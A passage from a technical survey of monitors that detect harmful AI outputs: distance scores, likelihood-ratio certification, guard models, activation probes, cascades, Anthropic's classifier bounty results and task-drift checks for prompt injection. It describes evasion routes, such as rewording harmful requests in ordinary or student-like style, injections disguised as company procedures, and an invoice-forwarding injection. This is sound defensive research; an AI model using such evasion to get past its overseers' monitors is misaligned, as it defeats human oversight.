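
A distance score can also supplement a guard model. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this on whole conversations, using a benchmark called MOOD. Existing guard models may already have been trained on almost any known failure, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour, then tested whether it could detect those seven.

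They used two measures of unfamiliarity alongside the guard model's score. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here one trained on safe conversations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With both added scores |
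|---|---|---|
| Harm of the kinds included in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 45.7% |

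The added scores helped most with jailbreaks, the only one of the seven left-out failures in which someone manipulates the model. With the best added score, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as one with 32 billion and no added score. But the added scores hardly helped with lies about tools or with insecure code. Feng and colleagues found that only a few tokens are unusual when a model lies about a tool, so averaging perplexity over the conversation hides them.

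### Comparing two likelihoods

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, developed a method for models that should stick to one subject. It scores responses by comparing two probabilities. *L*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the deployed model writes the response *y* when given the prompt *x*. *G*(*y*) is the probability that a small guide model, trained only on the permitted subject, writes the same response. The guide never receives the prompt. For a response of *N* tokens, the system accepts *y* if:

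log₂ [*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*

The operator chooses *k*. The rule multiplies it by *N* because the gap between the two models grows with the length of the response. If the system rejects a response, it generates another, and after *T* rejections it declines to answer.

Suppose the deployed model gives every token in a response a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the response is on the subject and 0.01 if it is not. The deployed model's probability per token is 2 times the guide's in the first case and 10 times in the second, and the base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1 and 3.3. With *k* = 2, the system accepts the on-subject response and rejects the off-subject one.

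This rule limits how often the system can give any particular response. On each attempt, it can output *y* only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is no greater than 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). With at most *T* attempts, the probability *M*(*y*|*x*) that the whole system outputs *y* satisfies:

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

The bound holds for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented, because the prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. A jailbreak that makes the deployed model more likely to write an off-topic response also raises the ratio, which makes rejection more likely. In the example, with one attempt, the probability of a particular ten-token off-topic response is at most about 1 in 100 trillion.

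Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the deployed model and a guide about one-fortieth of its size. At the setting that best separated the subjects, the rule rejected 99% of answers on other topics and 1% of medical ones. A stricter setting, which guaranteed that every off-topic answer in the test set had a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, rejected 15% of medical answers. On a medical benchmark, the system's score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% under that limit, and to 47.7% under a limit of 1 in 10 billion.

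The guarantee limits the probability of each off-topic response separately, so their combined probability can still be high. If 100,000 off-topic responses each have a limit of 1 in 100,000, the system could go off topic every time, and the number of possible responses is far larger than that. The method also requires the complete response, so users have to wait for it.

### When the detector responds to the topic

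A large distance shows that a response is unusual, but not why. Harmful prompts often cover different topics from ordinary ones, so a detector can do well in a test by detecting the topic rather than whether the response is safe.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a simple score, the similarity between a response's embedding and the average embedding of safe responses. The main tests used two datasets of human-labelled responses, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, so the topic could not reveal the label. Across four embedding models, the AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545, close to guessing. With one of these models, a threshold meant to catch 95% of unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF also flagged 94% of the safe ones. Ranking the PKU-SafeRLHF responses by length alone worked better, with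 an AUROC of 0.595.

Kadadekar also built classifiers that read only the prompt. On the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, they reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.831, because some prompts get unsafe responses more often than others. On the matched pairs, they scored exactly 0.5, since both responses in a pair have the same prompt. An AUROC of 0.8 on an unmatched dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector can judge responses.

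The safe average is also not enough because unsafe responses can be closer to it in direction than safe ones are. Suppose safe responses have an average similarity of 0.6 to the direction of their mean. Unsafe responses might average 0.4 and look less typical, or 0.8 and look more typical, and nobody can tell which from the safe sample alone. On a third dataset, Aegis, which language models had labeled, unsafe responses did look more typical, and the AUROC was 0.358 to 0.405.

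Kadadekar draws this conclusion only about similarity to a single average, not about Mahalanobis distance or other methods that model the spread of the safe data. But topic can distort the test of any detector if the safe and harmful examples come from different sources. T3 had an AUROC above 0.995 on programming, where the harmful examples were coding requests that broke a policy and the safe ones were general prompts. A detector that flagged all programming would also do well on this test. Ganguly and colleagues also report stable results in 14 languages, but they did not compare the harmful prompts with matched harmless ones in each language. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by including the harmless parts of their benchmarks in the safe sample.

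In one test, Ganguly and colleagues compared responses that people had preferred with ones they had rejected, using the same prompts for both. No method had an AUROC much above 0.5. They attribute this to profanity in many of the preferred responses. Kadadekar's results suggest that the shared prompts may also have contributed.

### Unusual but harmless requests

Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was missing from their safe sample. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4%, although its false positive rate on familiar conversations was 1%. If 1% of a million acceptable conversations were in Swahili, they would cause about 9,800 false alarms, almost as many as the other 990,000 conversations combined.

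New subjects and tasks can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues tested their frequent-concepts detector on harmless sentence completions and requests for help from two datasets it had not learned from. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model.

False alarm rates can also vary widely between familiar subjects. On Llama 3 8B, the same kind of threshold flagged more than half of the safe examples in 7 of the 98 clusters large enough to measure, and none in 71 others. A user working in one of those seven clusters could face frequent false alarms even when the overall rate looks acceptable.

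Defenders of the method reply that such errors are easy to correct. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the safe sample, the false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. The false positive rate on the new material fell to 4.1% or less, and the detector caught 68% to 98% of harmful examples.

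The researchers tested both corrections on the same language or datasets that the examples came from, so the results show little about how the corrections would work on an unfamiliar subject. Someone has to notice each new group of false alarms and confirm that the texts are harmless, and more groups will appear as traffic changes after release. The cluster adjustment also requires harmful examples, which gives up the main advantage of one-class detection. Chen and colleagues advise against using these detectors alone. They warn that an operator troubled by false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more real harm.

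Ganguly and colleagues argue that every safety method depends on its training data and that guard models also fail on unfamiliar material. The Base64 example shows that guard models can fail on unfamiliar attacks. But unfamiliar text does not always cause false alarms, since Feng and colleagues' guard model raised none on Swahili.

### Harmful content in ordinary wording

The opposite error occurs when a harmful response looks normal. The furniture shop's improper refund is one example. Likelihood ratios would also miss it, because refunds are part of the permitted subject. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. The guide model receives only the response, which would be a good answer to a question about tax returns. They also expect a small guide to confuse similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot could recommend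 the wrong treatment without triggering a rejection.

An attacker can look for this kind of gap. Emde and colleagues suggest that an attacker might target the likelihood method by telling the model to start its answer with a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability, which would make the whole response easier to accept. They consider this difficult because the attacker learns only whether the system accepted the response, and because the guide has never learned to write anything harmful. An attacker facing a distance score can simply rewrite a harmful request in an ordinary style.

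Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on one such attack, HILL, which rewrites harmful requests as questions from someone who seems to be a student of the subject. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98, and they conclude that disguised requests still differ from safe ones if the safe sample is good enough. The test had only 46 attack prompts. All the safe prompts came from one general collection of instructions, so T3 may have responded to the style of a student's question rather than to its harmful content. Testing T3 on harmless questions from real students, asked in the same style, would show whether it can distinguish them from HILL prompts.

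For borderline cases, Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a model that can reason about the user's intent. A modest number of harmful examples can also help. Kadadekar compared the average safe response with the average of 634 unsafe responses to other prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, then scored new responses by their position along the line between the two averages. On the matched pairs, this raised the AUROC from 0.457–0.501 to 0.625–0.693.

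## Train a detector on examples of both kinds

A detector trained on both harmful and safe examples usually catches more harmful responses than one trained only on safe examples. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a probe trained on both caught about twice as many harmful responses from Llama 3 8B as the best one-class detector at the same false positive rate. But someone has to collect and label the harmful examples, and the detector may miss harm that looks different from them.

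Most trained detectors are either guard models, which read the exchange as text, or probes, which read the monitored model's activations. An operator who rents a model through another company's interface usually cannot see the activations, so they need a guard model.

### Guard models at a fixed false positive rate

Many guard models output a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score with an adjustable threshold, the operator can divide the guard's probability for "unsafe" by its total probability for the two verdicts. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.6, the score is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33.

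A guard can also produce scores directly. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe such a model from the company Reflection AI. They removed 14 of a language model's 32 layers and replaced the part that predicts the next token with a classifier that gives 14 scores, one per category of harm. The guard learned its policy in training and does not read one at run time.

They compared it with seven other open models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses. For each model, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the safe items, then repeated the comparison with a limit of 10%. The table gives detection rates, and its last column compares each model's computation per item with that of Iris.

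| Model | Requests, 5% limit | Requests, 10% limit | Responses, 5% limit | Responses, 10% limit | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.1% | 84.4% | 39.5% | 76.2% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 66.1% | 74.9% | 35.4% | 67.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 62.3% | 70.4% | 31.0% | 63.7% | 3.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.2% | 80.5% | 48.3% | 87.0% | 10.0 |
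| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.6% | 87.3% | 31.0% | 78.6% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 43.2% | 57.9% | 66.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 40.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 76.3% | 2.0 |

Five of these models reason in writing before they give a verdict, and their scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, which makes the threshold hard to adjust. DeepSeek's written verdicts wrongly flagged 12.8% of safe responses. Getting that below 5% requires a threshold so high that it also discards most of the correct alerts, and the detection rate on responses falls to 31.0%. F1 scores don't show this problem. On requests, DeepSeek's F1 of 88.5 almost equalled Iris's 88.8, but with false alarms limited to 5%, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of harmful requests and Iris caught 78.6%.

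Reflection AI built both the winning model and the test, and language models labeled the responses. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris's average F1 was 81.6, slightly below Shieldstral's 81.9.

False positive rates also vary greatly from one test to another. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's report that covers 72,229 items in six languages and includes the vendor's own guards, gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless content. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, the same gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 4.8% of safe requests and 10.1% of safe responses. The vendor's 4B guard in *Exstill* came within one F1 point of the larger Qwen3Guard while flagging less than half as much harmless content. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards and finds that some block a lot of safe content, while others, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard,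 err mostly by missing harm. An operator therefore needs to measure both false positives and missed harm on its own traffic.

Even the 5% limit allows 50,000 false alarms per million acceptable responses, far too many for a monitor that interrupts live responses. Ovalle and colleagues designed their guard for teams that review logged conversations. Half of the difficulty levels in their test consist of borderline cases, so the guard's false positive rate may be lower on everyday traffic. But the results do not show how many harmful responses any of these guards would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rate Anthropic uses when it sets thresholds on WildChat.

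### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations. Cunningham and colleagues join the vectors from all layers into one long vector, *ψ*ₜ, for the token at position *t*. Their probe then computes:

*p*ₜ = *σ*(*W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

*W* holds one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant, *b*. The total, called a logit, can be any number, and *σ* turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of −4 gives a score of 0.02, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. Training changes only *W* and *b*, not the monitored model.

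This simple version makes two kinds of error. The first comes from single tokens. A word such as "toxin" may produce a high logit in a harmless biology lesson, and one high score is enough to stop a response. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

The window length *M* is 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have logits of −4 and one has a logit of 12. Without smoothing, that one token scores above 0.99 and triggers an alert. Averaging the logits gives −3, which is a score of 0.05. A harmful passage produces high logits on many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. Much longer windows made the probe worse, probably because they dilute short harmful passages. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

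The second error comes from the labels. Each training exchange has a single label, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Suppose two responses open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. The shared paragraph is acceptable, but ordinary training would push the probe's score for it towards 0.5, since half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful".

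To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues give each position a weight when they calculate the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × *ℓ*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = *e*^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ *e*^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the usual loss at one position, which is −ln *p*ₜ for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, with *p*ₜ now calculated from the smoothed logit. The constant *τ*, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high logits. If three positions have smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, their weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

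| Label of the exchange | Plain average of the losses | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to give the harmless opening low scores and the harm a high score. The plain average still penalises the low scores heavily, while the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the third position is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as much as the plain average does. The larger penalty suits a monitor in which one false alarm ends the response.

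Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak their models. The probe with both smoothing and weighting let the fewest attacks through, and the probe with neither let through the most. Using all the layers also helped. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

Another way to deal with harmless openings is to label smaller pieces of text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had a language model divide agent sessions into requests, actions and explanations, and label each piece. They trained a probe on more than a million of these pieces. The probe carries a small summary forward from token to token, so its score can depend on earlier messages. In matched comparisons, training with a label for each piece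 made the probe better at locating the harm, while training with one label for the whole session made it better at detecting whether the session contained any.

### Finding a harmful request in a very long prompt

How a probe combines its token scores is critical when the text is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed on Gemini. The study's probes read only prompts, so the results do not show how well they would judge responses.

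Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts filled with code, up to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Some of these prompts contained a harmful request. The table also covers short prompts: harmless questions about security, published jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

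| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks caught | Harmless security questions flagged | Published jailbreaks caught | Rewritten attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 11.4% | 29.5% | 52.4% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 7.8% | 99.6% | 4.7% | 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Probe, highest 10-token window | 1.2% | 97.0% | 6.7% | 97.6% | 57.5% |
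| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.7% | 93.9% | 14.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |

A harmful request of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average score. Using the highest single-token scores instead solves that problem, but then any token can cause a false alarm. Probes that did this flagged between 1.9% and 82% of the long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average of the scores in each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. This combines the smoothing in Anthropic's probe with the rule that one high score is enough to flag a prompt.

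No detector was best on every test, so Kramár and colleagues compared them by weighting each type of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, because attacks are very rare, and a false alarm on a security question counted less than half as much as a miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

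### What each detector costs

A probe adds little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues work through the example of Gemma 3 27B, which they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so a small guard model with 4 billion parameters does about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. The monitored model itself does about 54 billion, so the guard model adds about 15% to the computation and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

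Running a probe still slows the service somewhat, because the software has to move activations and hold each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured this on a model with 501 billion parameters and 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four.

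Cheaper detectors are not always less accurate. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in agent sessions, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model with a written policy, caught 72.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on a million examples labelled in the same way as the test, whereas Kimi K3 had only the prompt. On single requests, the text-reading models did better at low false positive rates. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while GLM-5.3-Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%.

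*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe also works only with the version of the model it was trained on. A guard model reads text, so an operator can keep using it when the monitored model changes.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the first detector costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *p* of the traffic, then:

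average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Cunningham and colleagues built one cascade from two guard models. The first needed about a third as much computation per input as the second, and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore needs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, or 43%, of the computation of running the second model on everything. The first model accounts for 77% of that total, so making the second more efficient would save little, and the operator should look for a more efficient first model.

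A probe takes almost no compute, and the one in Anthropic's later system passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the total falls to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The first detector can raise many false alarms, since each one only requires some extra computation. In Anthropic's later system, 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage and 0.05% ends in an alert, so the second stage confirms about one case in 110. But a harmful exchange that the first detector misses never reaches the second, so the cascade cannot catch more than its first stage does. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 88%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their two-model cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of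 known attacks.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's first system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses, both trained on examples that a model had generated from a constitution. Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

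One report seemed to succeed only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points for loosely related details.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons only, with a longer list of harmless subjects and new thresholds. In automated tests, these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 4,720 hours of attacks were on the stricter prototype, so they don't show how well these smaller classifiers resist attackers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme on the first generation found one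 universal jailbreak.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Anthropic also replaced the older pair of classifiers with the exchange classifier, because judging responses apart from prompts had missed some harmful exchanges. The two-model cascade then cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4, although a more efficient second model alone accounted for a factor of 3.

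The system that Anthropic described in January 2026 puts a probe first. When the probe's score exceeds a low threshold, a guard model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × guard logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the guard's is −6, the final logit is −1.6, which gives a score of 0.17. The guard's logit outweighs the probe's because it is further from zero.

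| System | Computation, older pair = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

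The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older safeguards' computation, not the model's. Anthropic estimates that the added computation is roughly 1% of the model's for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

### Two refusal rates for the older generation

The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older generation, while the 2025 paper reported 0.38%. The figures come from different classifiers, thresholds and measurements.

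The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that the chemical weapons classifiers caused on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed up to 0.5% more refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and a 5% false positive rate on single-turn ones. The 0.073% comes from the first week of live traffic for a later version of the same design. That version covered all four types of weapon, and Cunningham and colleagues set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The tighter limit is probably the main reason for the lower rate.

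The 87% fall in refusals that Anthropic announced is from the old rate of 0.38% to the new rate of 0.05%. Measured from 0.073%, the fall is 32%. The exchange classifier and the two-model cascade both refused less than the final system, so moving to a probe saved computation but did not reduce refusals. The 0.05% also comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic without acting on its alerts, whereas the other three rates come from systems in use.

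### How the attackers were organised and what they found

For all four systems, Anthropic gave attackers access to the protected model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It paid up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a method that got the model to answer them. To grade an answer, language models first listed the key points that a model without safeguards would include. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half the points that the unprotected model did. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a serious jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for other purposes.

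Attackers found four methods that got all eight questions answered despite the older pair of classifiers, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the two-model cascade, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, but none that got all eight questions answered.

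The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The case for reading the whole exchange is stronger, because all three newer systems do so and together they had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older pair's rate.

Anthropic also changed the conditions between campaigns. Before testing the cascades, it replaced four of the questions, gave attackers the old questions and grading lists for practice, and raised the rewards for methods that worked on every question. Better-prepared attackers should find more jailbreaks per query, so these changes may make the cascades look weaker than they are.

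### Why different mistakes are worth combining

Combining two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful responses. Together they still miss 10% if they always miss the same ones, but only 1% if their misses are independent. Raising an alert whenever either detector fires can nearly double the false alarms, so it is usually better to average their scores and set a new threshold.

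An invented example shows how much this can improve detection. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for acceptable responses and on 3.5 for harmful ones. A threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of acceptable responses. Averaging two such detectors narrows the curves without moving their centres, as long as the detectors' errors differ. The table gives the detection rate with the false positive rate held at 0.1%.

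| Detector | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| One detector alone | 66% |
| Average of two, errors correlated at 0.9 | 69% |
| Average of two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 83% |
| Average of two, independent errors | 97% |

Cunningham and colleagues saw this pattern in their 7,000 exchanges. The probe alone let through fewer attacks than the smaller guard model and almost as few as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger guard's worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two guards, which takes about a third more compute. The probe's scores were less strongly correlated with the larger guard's than the two guards' scores were with each other. The team chose the weights for each average on the test data, which makes the combinations look better than they are, but equal weights did almost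 as well for the probe and the guard.

The probe and the guards learned from similar examples, so the training data does not explain why their errors differ. Anthropic suggests that activations reveal suspicions that do not appear in the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with monitors that had to predict whether a user's hint or a prompt injection had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run. Others read activations that the same model produced from an altered copy of the conversation, such as a paraphrase or the same text put into one message.

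The monitors with the original activations beat the best altered version by no more than 0.014 in AUROC, though the advantage was larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. So most of the useful information was still available when the model reread the text. Oldfield and colleagues used the same model in each comparison, so their results leave open another explanation for Anthropic's finding. The probe draws on Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than either guard, and may benefit from that model's better understanding of the text.

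The Gemini results show the same kind of difference between a probe and a text-reading model. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 79% of the rewritten attacks and the selected probe caught 58%, but the probe caught more of the published jailbreaks and flagged half as many harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Unlike the first stage of Anthropic's system, this probe can raise an alert without a second check.

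The cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone when Flash decided 8% of cases. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these comparisons, so the lower cost is much better established than the higher accuracy.

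## Compare an agent's actions with the task it was given

An agent that obeys a prompt injection may produce nothing harmful in itself. Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Summarise today's unread messages," and one message tells the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The assistant then proposes a tool call, a structured request to the mail software, to forward message 14 to that address. People forward invoices every day, so the call wouldn't match a list of banned content. It is wrong only because the user asked for a summary.

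The norm here is the user's task, and the monitor has to decide whether each action serves it. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) calls a departure from the task "task drift" and treats it as a security failure even when the instruction planted in outside text is harmless, because such text should never work as a command.

Many existing filters instead search everything the agent reads for planted instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested such filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The filter ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs, the text that tools return to the agent. Because one task involves several outputs, the filter would have stopped 69.1% of harmless tasks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of harmless outputs, but it misses many attacks. In *AgentDyn*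 (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 27.2% of cases with Prompt Guard 2 and 37.8% without it.

An attacker can also avoid suspicious wording. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection written as a company onboarding procedure that required staff to send all Slack messages to an outside site. It got past a language model meant to remove planted instructions.

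A task-based monitor has to check the details of an action as well as its type. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to a manager, an attacker would only need to change the address.

### Ask a second model whether the action serves the request

The most direct method uses a language model as a judge. The software holds each proposed tool call, shows the judge the call and the user's request, and runs the call only if the judge approves. A mismatch between the request and the call triggers an alert before the action takes effect. The method adds one model call per proposed action, and the agent waits for each verdict.

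The judge must allow steps the user never mentioned. To summarise today's messages, the assistant has to list the inbox and open each message. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must look up today's date before showing today's calendar. An early judge, described in *The Task Shield* (2024), counts a call as aligned if it contributes to the task directly or as a reasonable intermediate step.

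Designers disagree about how much the judge should read. The judge in Google's Chrome browser, called the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot feed it instructions directly (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). But this also leaves the judge with less evidence. If the user asks the agent to pay the amount on an invoice, for example, the judge cannot check the amount without reading the invoice. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reads the request, the full arguments of the call and up to 20 earlier steps. It blocks the action if the judge crashes or takes too long.

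A guard can also give more than a yes-or-no verdict. *OSGuard* (2026) separates unrelated actions from unsafe ones, and forwarding the invoice would count as unrelated. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) also flags an action when the request has another reasonable interpretation. If the user asks the assistant to email Sam and the address book lists two Sams, this guard should stop the email.

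Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, use a judge only after looking for evidence that outside text caused the action. At each step, the agent also predicts one to three tools that it may need next. If it then proposes a different tool, ActGuard finds the five passages of outside text most closely related to the proposal. It hides each passage in turn and uses a small model to measure how the probabilities of the tools change:

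score = ln(*p* / *p*′) − ln(*q* / *q*′)

Here *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities of the proposed tool with the passage visible and hidden, and *q* and *q*′ are the corresponding probabilities for the most likely expected tool. The full formula also adjusts for the length of the tools' names. Suppose the assistant should open the next message but proposes to forward one. With the planted line visible, forwarding has a probability of 0.6 and opening has a probability of 0.2. With the line hidden, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.8. The score is ln 60 − ln 0.25, or about 5.5.

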